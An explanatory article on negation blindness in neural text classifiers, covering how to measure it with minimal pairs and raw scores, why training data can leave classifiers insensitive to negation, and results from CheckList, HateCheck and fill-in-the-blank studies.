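# Negation blindness in neural text classifiers and what attribution methods show about it

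## What negation blindness is

Negation blindness is a fault in language-processing systems in which negating a word that matters to the output changes the output little or not at all. Suppose a program sorts incident reports by severity. One report reads "the worker suffered a fracture", and another, otherwise identical, reads "the worker suffered no fracture". A program with this fault scores both as severe because "fracture" raises the score about as much with "no" in front of it as without.

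Negation is common enough for negation blindness to matter. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites counts of negation in over 28% of sentences from books and over 13% of sentences from biomedical papers. In medical records, the share of medical terms that are negated depends heavily on the kind of document. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* (van Es, Reteig and colleagues, 2023) mentions an estimate that more than half of all medical terms are negated in certain clinical text, but annotators marked 1,748 of 12,419 terms, or about 14%, as negated in the study's own collection of Dutch records.

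### From text to score

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "severe" and "not severe". Many current classifiers are transformers, a type of neural network. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how developers build such classifiers, with Google's BERT as the main example.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries in the original BERT). *NegBERT* (2019), a paper on a system for finding negations, shows the word "negation" split into "nega" and "tion". Each token then receives a word vector, a list of numbers (768 in BERT) that represents it inside the network. At first, "fracture" has the same vector in every sentence, apart from an addition that marks its position. The network's layers then mix in information from the other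 tokens, so that by the last layer the vector for "fracture" after "no" can differ from the vector for "fracture" after "a". A transformer can therefore register a negation, but only testing can show whether a particular trained classifier uses this ability.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers hide or alter some of the tokens in a very large body of text and adjust the network until it predicts the originals well. In fine-tuning, they add a small classifier on top of the pretrained network and train it further on labelled examples, such as old incident reports with severity ratings.

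The added part usually works from one vector, that of a special token at the start of every text. It multiplies the numbers in that vector by learned weights and adds them up. The result is a raw score, or logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. For a choice between two classes, a standard formula turns the logit *z* into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A logit of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a logit of 3 becomes 0.95, and a logit of −2 becomes 0.12. The formula squeezes large scores together, so a real change in the raw score may barely change the probability. Logits of 5 and 7, for example, both give probabilities above 0.99.

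### Cues, scope and negated mentions

A negation cue is a word or affix that negates. Tan and Blanco sort cues into single words ("not", "without", "deny"), multi-word expressions ("no longer") and affixes ("un-" in "unadjusted", "-less" in "careless"). Their list has 214 cues, 167 of them affixal. In "the worker was uninjured", the cue "un-" and the word it negates form a single word, and the software that splits text into tokens may or may not separate them.

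Medical writers usually negate with words other than "not". *Negated bio-events* (Nawaz, Thompson and Ananiadou, 2013) reports an earlier count over 40 medical documents in which "no" made up 49% of negations, "denies" or "denied" 21%, "not" 13% and "without" 10%. A test that negates everything with "not" would miss most of that usage. Van Es and colleagues also found notes that negate a symptom with a minus sign after it.

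The scope of a cue is the part of the sentence that it applies to. *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (2024) has a stricter wording: the scope is the area whose content changes from true to false, or the reverse, because the cue is there. Annotation schemes disagree about the edges. According to *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution* (2021), the scheme for a corpus of Conan Doyle stories puts the subject of the sentence inside the scope and the cue outside it, unlike the scheme for the biomedical corpus BioScope. For testing a classifier those edges seldom matter. What matters is whether the keyword, the word that drives the prediction, falls inside. If it does, that occurrence is a negated mention. "Fracture" is a negated mention in all of these:

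- "The worker did not suffer a fracture."
- "The worker denies any fracture."
- "The worker got away without a fracture."

In "There was no delay, and a fracture was found", the cue "no" applies to "delay", so the fracture is not negated. Real notes contain many such cases. Van Es and colleagues give "no abdominal pain, abrasion on leg", where the abrasion is real, and "No signs of infection, but pneumonia persists", where "but" ends the scope of the negation. Punctuation is a poor guide to scope, since a comma ends it after "no abdominal pain" but not after "fever" in "no fever, cough or rash".

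A word inside the scope of a negation may still describe something that happened. *Negation in Cognitive Reasoning* (2020) gives the example "They didn't release the UFO files until 2008", where "release" is inside the scope but the files did come out. Nawaz and colleagues cite a comparison of two biomedical corpora in which only 51% of the biological events named inside a negation cue's scope were actually negated. Tests therefore need plain sentences in which the negation clearly denies the keyword and nothing else.

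### Measuring sensitivity with three scores

Measuring the fault takes three versions of one text:

- with the keyword: "The worker slipped on the stairs and suffered a fracture."
- with the keyword negated: "The worker slipped on the stairs and suffered no fracture."
- without the keyword: "The worker slipped on the stairs."

The versions with "a fracture" and "no fracture" form a minimal pair, meaning two texts that differ only in the feature under test. Write *s*(with), *s*(negated) and *s*(without) for the classifier's raw scores. The keyword's whole effect is *s*(with) − *s*(without). The part of that effect which the negation takes away is *s*(with) − *s*(negated). Sensitivity to negation is the one divided by the other:

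sensitivity = [*s*(with) − *s*(negated)] / [*s*(with) − *s*(without)]

A value of 1 means the negation cancels the keyword's effect entirely, and a value of 0 means it cancels none of it. The scores in this table are invented to illustrate the cases.

| Sensitivity to negation | *s*(with) | *s*(negated) | *s*(without) | Ratio | Probability of "severe" for the negated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
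| Full | 3.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Partial | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| Absent | 3.0 | 2.9 | −2.0 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Negation blindness covers the bottom row and cases close to it. No natural threshold separates "blind" from "partly sensitive", so the number is more informative than either term. In the partial case, negation removes two fifths of the keyword's effect but the classifier still returns "severe", so a test that recorded only the label would count this as complete blindness. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models that generate text, where negation moves the raw scores in the right direction but the answer often stays wrong.

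The measure fails without a score for the text that omits the keyword, which is easy to leave out. For example, negation might lower the raw score from 3.0 to 1.0. If the report scores −2.0 with no mention of a fracture, negation has removed only 40% of the keyword's effect. If that report scores 1.0, because the words about the stairs already raise the score, the same fall removes the whole effect and counts as full sensitivity.

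Raw scores suit this purpose better than probabilities. If we add a sentence about a fire to all three texts and it raises every score in the partial row by 4, the ratio is still 0.4. But the probabilities for the fracture and its denial rise from 0.95 and 0.73 to 0.999 and 0.993, and a reader who saw only the new probabilities would conclude that the negation had almost no effect.

A good classifier need not have a ratio of exactly 1, because denying a fracture is different from never mentioning one. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* uses the term "pertinent negatives" for findings that a patient record describes as absent. If somebody checked for a fracture and found none, the classifier's score might reasonably be lower than for a report that doesn't mention fractures, which gives a ratio above 1. The score might also be a little higher, because people tend to check for fractures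 after bad falls, which gives a ratio below 1. The ratio is a sound guide to gross failures, but whether 0.9 or 1.1 is better depends on what the classifier is for.

The three scores also do not show which words produced the output. To study this, researchers often use attribution scores, which are a given method's measure of how much each input word contributed to the output. A large positive score for "fracture" in "no fracture" may be evidence of negation blindness, depending on how the method calculates it.

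### The cue shortcut and missing knowledge

A classifier can pass the three-score test even if it has only learned to lower the severity score whenever "no" appears. The score for "The worker suffered no fracture" might fall from 3.0 to −1.5, a ratio of 0.9, which looks close to ideal. But the score for "There was no delay, and a fracture was found" would also fall to −1.5, and the classifier would label a real fracture "not severe". This is called the cue shortcut, where the model reacts to a cue regardless of what the cue applies to. *From No to Know* (2025), a survey of negation in models that handle text, images and sound, warns that adding more negative examples to the training data does not necessarily improve comprehension, since models often rely on superficial cues. Detecting the shortcut requires another text, in which the cue does not negate the keyword. The score for that text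 should stay high.

With a keyword that signals danger, such as "fracture", negation blindness produces false alarms and the cue shortcut produces missed cases. With a keyword that signals safety, the reverse is true. If "conscious" lowers the severity score, a classifier blind to negation will give "the worker was not conscious" too low a score.

Missing knowledge is a separate problem from negation blindness. "Haemothorax" means blood in the chest cavity, and a classifier that rarely or never saw the word in training may give the same score to a report that mentions a haemothorax, a report that denies one and a report that omits the subject. The negation then has no effect because the keyword itself has none. Both differences in the formula are zero, so the ratio is undefined. When the keyword's effect is small but not zero, the ratio exists, but tiny changes in the scores can change it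 greatly. Sensitivity to negation is therefore worth computing only for words that the classifier has been shown to respond to.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "negation blindness" was first used for image generation. In *Negation Blindness in Large Language Models*, Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2024) asked three chatbots for images that left something out. GPT-4 and Copilot produced a wrong image all five times they were asked in English for an elephant with no tusks, and Gemini did so four times out of five. The abstract calls this fault both "the NO Syndrome" and "negation blindness". Both names had spread to text by March 2025, when *Negation* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025) used them for language models that judge whether one statement follows from another.

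In their EMNLP paper *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, Kim, Koo and Lim (2025) defined the phrase more exactly for questions put to language models. A model shows negation blindness when it answers a positive question correctly and then gives the same answer to the negated question. In their example, the model Mistral-7B received a passage about the guitarist Jimi Hendrix. It answered "Jimi Hendrix" both when asked who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967 and when asked who did not. The positive answer must be correct to rule out missing knowledge as the cause. A model that fails both questions has probably not understood the passage, so its failure is little evidence of how it handles negation.

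Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, applied the term to a much simpler tool, the keyword lexicon. A keyword lexicon lists words under headings such as "certain" or "negative" and scores a text by counting matches. Chen used one on interviews with public figures. In one interview, the investor Ray Dalio spoke of being relatively confident of some things, "but never absolutely totally confident". The lexicon scored the sentence as emphatic certainty because it matched "absolutely", "certain" (in an earlier clause about bets that were "not the certain bets"), and "never", which is itself on the list of certainty words.

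Because the lexicon lists "never" as a certainty word, adding it raises the certainty score instead of leaving it unchanged. "Absolutely totally confident" contains one listed word and "never absolutely totally confident" contains two, so the denial of certainty scores higher than the assertion. On the three-score measure, with "absolutely" as the keyword, the result is −1. The lexicon did have a negation rule, which counted "not stable" as negative, but it applied only to words of positive or negative feeling and not to certainty words.

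The lexicon flagged 547 Dalio sentences as highly certain, but a language model put 223 of them (41%) in another class. These disagreements were not checked against human judgement, and some involve errors unrelated to negation, such as counting the "certain" in "a certain body" as confidence.

In a neural text classifier, as in these other uses, negation blindness means that the output does not respond as it should when a text negates something that matters. The setting differs from both Kim's and Chen's. A lexicon that counts words without a rule for negation cannot respond correctly to negation in any text, whereas a transformer can combine "no" with "fracture" but may not have learned to. A classifier also returns a raw score, so we can measure how much of a word's effect remains after negation, while Kim and colleagues compare two answers and find them the same or different.

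## Why training can leave a classifier insensitive to negation

To combine "no" with "fracture", a transformer has to carry information from "no" to the position of "fracture", change the vector there, and keep that change until the final score. A failure at any of these steps can leave the classifier insensitive to the negation. Training tends to correct failures that cause many errors on the training texts, but in many collections, missing a negation causes very few.

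### The computation that negation requires

The effect of a cue such as "not" has to depend on the keyword, because no fixed number of points would suit every sentence. A program that subtracted the same amount each time would be using the cue shortcut, and it would lower the score for "the worker was not conscious", where "not" should raise it.

A transformer can handle negation with two parts of each layer. Attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of other tokens' vectors, so in "no fracture" it can copy information about "no" into the vector for "fracture". A small network then processes each vector separately and can turn the mixture into a representation of an absent fracture.

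*How Language Models Process Negation* traces such steps in two text generators, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In a prompt such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", attention moves information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". Middle layers then build a representation of the whole phrase, which favours answers like "mammal". (The final answer is still often wrong, because some attention components in late layers favour words associated with "amphibian".)

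Not every model of this size learns the computation. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave seven models statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a claim was true, false or impossible to determine. Here "John visited PlaceA" is false, but "John visited PlaceB" is undetermined, so a model that reacts only to "did not" gives wrong answers. Three models scored above 85% on every test. The other four scored below 60% when the statement and the claim described different events. Some prompts contained one relevant statement and two irrelevant ones. In these, adding or removing a negation in the relevant statement changed the true-or-false score of the model Qwen3-8B 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant one.

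The evidence from BERT and its relative RoBERTa, which developers often fine-tune as classifiers, covers only the first step. *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* describes small classifiers that used the vector of one randomly chosen word to predict whether "not" occurred elsewhere in the sentence. They were right 72% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At equal distances from "not", accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher for words inside its scope. But the same method detected "house", "often", "big" and "wrote" about as well. Any word seems to leave a trace in the vectors of its neighbours, so a trace of "not" in the vector for "fracture" does not show that the vector represents an absent fracture.

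### Losing the cue in a long text

Some classifiers use mean pooling, which averages all the token vectors, instead of relying on the special token at the start of the text.

Suppose a classifier averages the token vectors of a 200-token report, and attention has spread information about "fracture" to 40 of those vectors, shifting each by one unit in the direction that raises the severity score. The average shifts by 40/200, or 0.2. If "no" has changed only its own vector, by one unit in the opposite direction, the average moves back by 1/200, or 0.005. The negation has removed 2.5% of the keyword's effect, a sensitivity of 0.025. If "no" had changed the vector for "fracture" before that information spread, the whole shift of 0.2 could have disappeared.

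The keyword "fracture" outweighs the negation cue because it has affected 40 vectors and the cue has affected only one. Averaging alone does not cause the fault, since it divides both contributions by 200.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, proved a related result for whole sentences. Let *C*pair be the average distance between the vectors of *k* sentences, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. Let *C*mean be the average distance between those vectors and their pooled vector. Then:

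*C*mean = 1 − √(1 − *C*pair × (*k* − 1)/*k*)

If the average distance between ten sentences is 0.2, the pooled vector is on average 0.09 from each sentence. If the distance between sentences rises to 0.5, because the report moves from the weather to the ladder to the injury, the pooled vector is on average 0.26 from each. The proof assumes equal weights, but the two distances also rose together (rank correlation 0.88) when a real model processed ten sentences as one text. Gao and colleagues did not study negation, so applying the result to one small word in a report is an extrapolation.

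Pooling may matter less than the example suggests. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), which introduced a version of BERT that produces one vector per sentence, reports that the choice between the average, the maximum and the special token made little difference when the training task was classification. Training can apparently compensate for the pooling method if doing so improves performance on the task.

### How much accuracy there is to gain

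Suppose a developer trains a severity classifier on 10,000 incident reports. For simplicity, a report counts as severe only if somebody had a fracture. The word "fracture" occurs in 500 reports, and 25 of those negate it. A rule that labels every report containing the word as severe makes 25 errors, so it is 99.75% accurate, and learning negation can improve accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points.

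The classifier also has to learn several cues from those 25 reports. If they follow the medical counts that Nawaz and colleagues cite, about 12 use "no", five use "denies" and three use "not". A large network could instead reduce its error by memorising unrelated details of the 25 texts, and would then learn nothing that applies to a new report.

Now suppose that 400 of the 500 mentions are negated, as may happen in radiology, where reports often list what a scan did not show. The keyword rule makes 400 errors and its accuracy falls to 96%. A classifier that follows this rule could now gain 4 percentage points of accuracy by learning negation, 16 times as much as before.

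However, a classifier can avoid most of those errors without learning negation. If it always answers "not severe", it is wrong only on the 100 real fractures.

| Negated mentions out of 500 | Errors if "fracture" always means "severe" | Errors if the answer is always "not severe" | Most that negation can add to the better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 475 | 0.25 points |
| 250 | 250 | 250 | 2.5 points |
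| 400 | 400 | 100 | 1 point |

By this count, the incentive is largest when half of the mentions are negated. Training uses probabilities rather than right and wrong answers, but the pattern is similar. A classifier that cannot tell negated mentions from real ones does best to give every mention a probability of "severe" equal to the share that are real, which is 0.95 with 25 negated mentions and 0.20 with 400. In the first case it raises false alarms over denied fractures, and in the second it misses real fractures.

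Negation blindness should therefore depend on how often the training texts negate the keyword. The same classifier might respond well to "no fever" if its training reports often include negated mentions of fever, and badly to "no amputation" if they rarely include negated mentions of amputation. The three-score measure could be used to test this prediction for each keyword. The prediction would fail if the classifier learned from "no fever" how to treat "no" before any word, or if it had already learned this in pretraining.

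Frequency is probably not the only influence. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises a study by Lovering and colleagues, who could predict how much a feature influenced a model's decisions from how easy it was to extract after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contained. A single word is presumably easier to extract than a word combined with a negation cue. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) mentions a similar result by Hermann and Lampinen, whose image models sometimes relied on a feature with a simple, linear relation to the label even though a feature with a more complicated relation predicted the label better.

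### Negation in real training data

The invented reports resemble some real datasets. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) examined eight datasets widely used to train and test language models. In seven of them, between 0.8% and 16% of sentences contained a negation, compared with 23% to 30% in general English. They also checked by hand whether removing the negation would change the correct answer. In SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, removing it made no difference in 63% of cases. For instance, "unrelenting wretchedness" and "relenting wretchedness" are both negative. Removing the negation made no difference in 97.4% of cases in QQP, where the task is to tell whether two questions mean the same, and in 97.7% of cases in QNLI, where the task is to tell whether a sentence answers a question.

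Hossain and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on these datasets and compared its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, on the two kinds of negation. On SST-2 it scored 0.95 where the negation could be ignored and 0.86 where it mattered. On QNLI the scores were 0.92 and 0.67.

These drops fit the incentive account, but their sizes do not follow it closely. The score fell by 21% on QQP, where almost every negation can be ignored, and by 24% on a set of common-sense questions where fewer than half can. This is only weak evidence against a simple link between the size of the drop and how often negation can be ignored. The tasks differ in many other ways, and the percentages imply that only about 26 QQP examples and 20 QNLI examples had a negation that mattered.

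### Data that teach the cue shortcut

Labelled data can also teach the opposite fault, the cue shortcut. The classic case is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). To build two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed paid online workers a premise and asked them to write a hypothesis for each label. An easy way to write a contradiction is to negate something. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was "not taking money for any of her sticks".

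Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be close to impossible without the premise, but the classifier was right 67% of the time on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34%, and about 53% of the time on MultiNLI. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. Negation words explain only part of the 67%, because "sleeping" and "cat" also pointed to contradiction and long hypotheses tended to be neutral.

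Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets and did better on six of them than always guessing the most common label. They also calculated how often each word appeared with each label. In SNLI, "Nobody" appeared with contradiction in all 52 of its occurrences, and "no" in 84% of its 31. A word unrelated to the label would appear with contradiction about a third of the time.

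Training gives a classifier little incentive to learn cases that are rare in its data. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) used a MultiNLI training set of 206,175 examples, of which only 1,521 were entailments containing one of four negation words. A classifier that never answers "entailment" when it finds such a word therefore loses at most 0.74 percentage points of training accuracy. Standard models tended to do worst on neutral examples with negation words, as expected if they treat those words as a sign of contradiction.

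How closely negation words are tied to contradiction depends partly on who writes the examples. In the Indonesian dataset described in *IndoNLI* (2021), the three words most closely tied to contradiction were all negation words when lay people wrote the hypotheses, but only one was when experts wrote them. Deleting contradictions that contain negation words afterwards is less reliable. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if developers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

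### Testing whether a classifier uses a pattern

A pattern in the data is only an opportunity, and a particular classifier may not take it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe an automated way to find out:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
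2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. The program looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If the classifier gives them the pattern's usual label more often than it does without the pattern, the pattern moves to the last step.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code from the first step confirms the removal, and a second language model checks the label. The pattern counts as used if the classifier's probability for the usual label falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

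In MultiNLI, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contained a negation word as when it did not. Removing these words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points on average, and both BERT and RoBERTa passed the test for using them. Three narrower patterns involving negation or words like "always" affected only BERT, although both models had learned from the same data.

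Another pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had an odds ratio of 10.01, yet the test did not show that either model used it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong association in the data need not affect the model. The general point is sound, but this result is weak evidence for it, because the average fall was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation words in general, and the test used only 27 pairs of texts.

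The rewriting also has limits. It often removes several patterns at once, so the measured drop is an upper bound for any one of them. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 rewritten inference examples had clearly kept their label. The method looks for outputs that change when they should stay the same, so it cannot detect negation blindness, where the output stays the same when it should change.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps on RewardBench2, a set of AI responses marked as chosen or rejected, which developers use to evaluate reward models (models that score the responses of other AI systems). In its safety portion, the odds of being chosen were 10.2 times as high for responses with "cannot", "can't" or "unable" as for those without. The reported figures imply that about 67% of responses with these words were chosen, against about 17% of the others. They tested no reward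 model on this data, so the result does not show that any model scores responses higher for containing these words. Some of the association is also legitimate, because refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request.

### Demonstrated and inferred parts of the account

Experiments show that transformers, at least those that generate text, can combine a negation cue with the word it negates, and that BERT and RoBERTa use negation words as a shortcut after training on MultiNLI. The explanation for negation blindness is less certain. The arithmetic shows how little a classifier may gain by learning negation, but not that a real classifier stops learning for that reason. The example with 200 tokens shows how a cue could get lost, but nobody in these studies measured whether that happens in a severity classifier.

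To test the frequency prediction directly, researchers could fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on versions of the same incident reports in which 5%, 20%, 50% or 80% of the fracture mentions are negated, with the labels corrected to match. They would then compute each copy's sensitivity to negation on the same new sentences. Existing experiments that add negated examples to the training data are similar, but most aim to repair a model rather than measure how its sensitivity changes with the share of negated mentions.

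## Tests that compare a sentence with its negation

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on labelled texts held out from training. These normally come from the same collection as the training texts and contain just as few negations that matter. A rule that ignores negation would therefore do about as well on them as it did in training.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) report results for BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The models were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate, respectively, on held-out reviews that contained a negation, about one point below their accuracy on all reviews. But on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT was wrong 84.8% of the time. A model can do well on the held-out reviews and still fail on such sentences because most negations in SST-2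 do not affect the correct label, as Hossain and colleagues found.

### Building and scoring a test

Researchers usually generate test sentences from templates. One of Ribeiro's templates is "I (negation) (positive verb) the (thing)". A program can fill it with two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service") to produce 12 sentences. The correct label for all of them is "negative".

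In a minimal-pair test, the program also produces each sentence without the negation. The strictest way to score the test is to count a pair as correct only if the classifier labels both sentences correctly. Suppose there are 100 pairs like "suffered a fracture" and "suffered no fracture":

| Classifier | Sentences right, out of 200 | Pairs right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | about 100 | about 25 |
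| Ignores negation | 100 | 0 |
| Uses the cue shortcut | 200 | 100 |

Scoring each sentence separately can't distinguish a classifier that ignores negation from one that guesses, but scoring sentences in pairs can. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) scores search systems by pairs. Each system receives two queries that differ only in a negation and gets credit only if it ranks the right document higher for both.

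The affirmative sentence in each pair also shows whether the classifier responds to the keyword at all. However, a classifier can get a perfect score by changing the label whenever "no" appears, because the word appears only in sentences where the label should change. The test therefore still needs texts in which "no" negates something other than the keyword.

### Sentiment and duplicate questions

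The negation tests for sentiment in Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList method use single sentences instead of pairs, but separate tests of plain sentences serve as a control. The researchers tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews, along with the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They tested the commercial services in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system got wrong.

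| Type of sentence | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain positive or negative: "I despised that aircraft." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Negated negative: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated positive, with words in between: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
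| Plain neutral: "The company is Australian." | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Negated neutral: "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

The low failure rates on plain positive and negative sentences rule out missing knowledge as the main cause. The sentences about the pilot give the clearest evidence of negation blindness. Their correct label is "negative", so a classifier could pass just by treating "wouldn't" as a sign of negative sentiment, yet the commercial services failed almost every time. Distance between the cue and the keyword probably contributes, but it can't be the only cause, because Google's service also failed 76.4% of the sentences built like "I didn't love the food."

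An error on "The food is not poor" is harder to interpret, because a classifier could call the sentence negative either by ignoring "not" or by treating "not" as negative in itself. The neutral sentences help to separate these explanations. Amazon's service misclassified 4.8% of plain neutral sentences and 74.2% of negated ones. If it labelled most of those as negative, which seems likely, it was using the cue shortcut. It may therefore have overreacted to a cue next to a neutral word and ignored one that was further from its keyword. We can learn little from the neutral sentences about BERT and RoBERTa, because their training data had no neutral label and they misclassified most neutral sentences even without a cue.

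CheckList also has questions that the writer answers, such as "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." All five systems failed more than half of the tests in which the answer was "No". When the answer was "Yes", BERT and RoBERTa failed fewer than 4% and the commercial services failed between 9% and 58%.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned to decide whether two questions mean the same, using QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora. RoBERTa never confused becoming "a biased person" with becoming "a person who is not biased", while BERT did so 18.6% of the time. However, RoBERTa failed on 88.6% of pairs like "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative", which do mean the same, and BERT failed on 81.6%. A model that answers "different" whenever only one question contains "not" would produce nearly the same results as RoBERTa on these two tests. But RoBERTa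 also failed on every pair like "more optimistic" and "less pessimistic", where neither question contains "not", so it may not have learned to match opposites.

The words that fill a template can matter as much as the negation. A version of BERT trained to answer questions about a passage received texts like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and the question "Who is a doctor?" When the text said the man was not a doctor, the model still chose him 89.1% of the time. When the text said the woman was not a doctor, the model chose her only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" the pattern reversed, and the model wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. A test that used only one of these combinations would give a misleading failure rate for negation.

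### Hate speech

A moderation system that looks for hateful words may remove posts that oppose hatred. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HATECHECK*, built 29 tests for classifiers that detect hate speech, with 3,728 short texts in all. Two of the tests concern negation:

- Test F14 has 140 hateful texts that negate something positive, such as a statement that the lives of a group "do not matter".
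- Test F15 has 133 texts that negate something hateful and are therefore not hateful, such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

Five people checked the label of every text, and the researchers discarded any text whose label fewer than four of them agreed with. They then tested two commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, and two versions of BERT, one trained on the Davidson collection of tweets and the other on the Founta collection.

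| Model | Accuracy on F14 (hateful) | Accuracy on F15 (not hateful) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Davidson tweets | 85.0% | 12.8% |
| BERT, Founta tweets | 60.7% | 12.0% |
| Perspective | 96.4% | 3.8% |
| SiftNinja | 2.9% | 96.2% |

The two columns need to be read together. A classifier that cannot tell the two sets of texts apart labels the same share of each as hateful, so its two accuracies add up to 100%. The sum is 100.2% for Perspective, 99.1% for SiftNinja and 97.8% for BERT with the Davidson tweets. SiftNinja's 96.2% does not show that it understood negated hate, because it labelled almost everything as not hateful. The sum for BERT with the Founta tweets is only 72.7%, because it labelled 88% of the harmless texts as hateful but 61% of the hateful ones.

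Another HateCheck test has positive statements about the same groups, such as expressions of love. BERT fine-tuned on the Davidson tweets labelled 78.3% of these as hateful, so negation may have contributed little to its 85.0% on F14. Perspective labelled 46.0% of the positive statements as hateful, compared with 96.4% of the negated statements in F14. This larger gap suggests that negation affected its output, although the two sets also differ in other words.

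In *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to ten other languages. They trained one multilingual model on hate speech data in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Its accuracy on negated hate ranged from 10.0% in Hindi to 43.6% in Mandarin. In each language, its accuracies on negated hate and on hate expressed through negation add up to between 98% and 116%, so the model was at best slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. Training on hate speech data in the same language gave no clear advantage. Accuracy on negated hate was 33.6% in Italian and 19.3% in Portuguese, both lower than in Mandarin, which was not in the hate speech training data.

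*Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, still cites HateCheck as a prominent example of how to audit them. But HateCheck's English results for commercial services date from December 2020 and January 2021, so they cannot show how moderation systems handle negation now.

### Filling in a blank

Some tests examine a language model before it is fine-tuned as a classifier. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) gave BERT sentences with the last word missing and compared the probabilities of two possible completions. For "A robin is a", the completions were "bird" and "tree". Two sizes of BERT gave the true word the higher probability in 100% of the affirmative sentences but in 0% of the negated ones, such as "A robin is not a", where "tree" is the true completion. The sentences came from a 1983 experiment on people, in which an early brain response to the last word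 also did not adjust to the negation.

The 0% result is weaker evidence of negation blindness than it seems. Pretraining teaches a model to predict likely words rather than true ones, and people rarely write that a robin is not a tree. The comparison also misses partial sensitivity to negation. If "not" reduced the probability of "bird" from 0.6 to 0.05 but "tree" stayed at 0.001, the model would still fail because "bird" would remain more likely.

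BERT did much better on sentences that people are more likely to write, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", where the choices were "easy" and "difficult". The smaller BERT gave the true word the higher probability in 87.5% of these negative sentences, and the larger one in 100%. Both scored 0% on negative sentences written to sound less natural, such as one denying that vitamins are very bad. There were only 16 of these extra items, so each percentage is based on a handful of sentences. Ettinger suspects that the natural sentences were easier because similar statements are more common in the training data.

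Kassner and Schütze (2020) also compared sentences with and without a negation. Adding the negation changed the models' predictions little or not at all, according to Kletz, Amsili and Candito in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024). Gubelmann and Handschuh replied in *Context matters* (2022) that such tests mix negation with factual knowledge. A model may link "robin" to "bird" so strongly that the link outweighs "not", even if the model can process negation elsewhere. Also, "A robin is a" has only a few good completions, while "A robin is not a" has a huge number.

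Gubelmann and Handschuh instead put all the necessary information in the text. One sentence states that Jessica "doesn't like to sail", and the next states what she does like to do, with a blank for the verb. "Sail" is then impossible, regardless of any world knowledge in the model. Some models were sensitive to the negation here.

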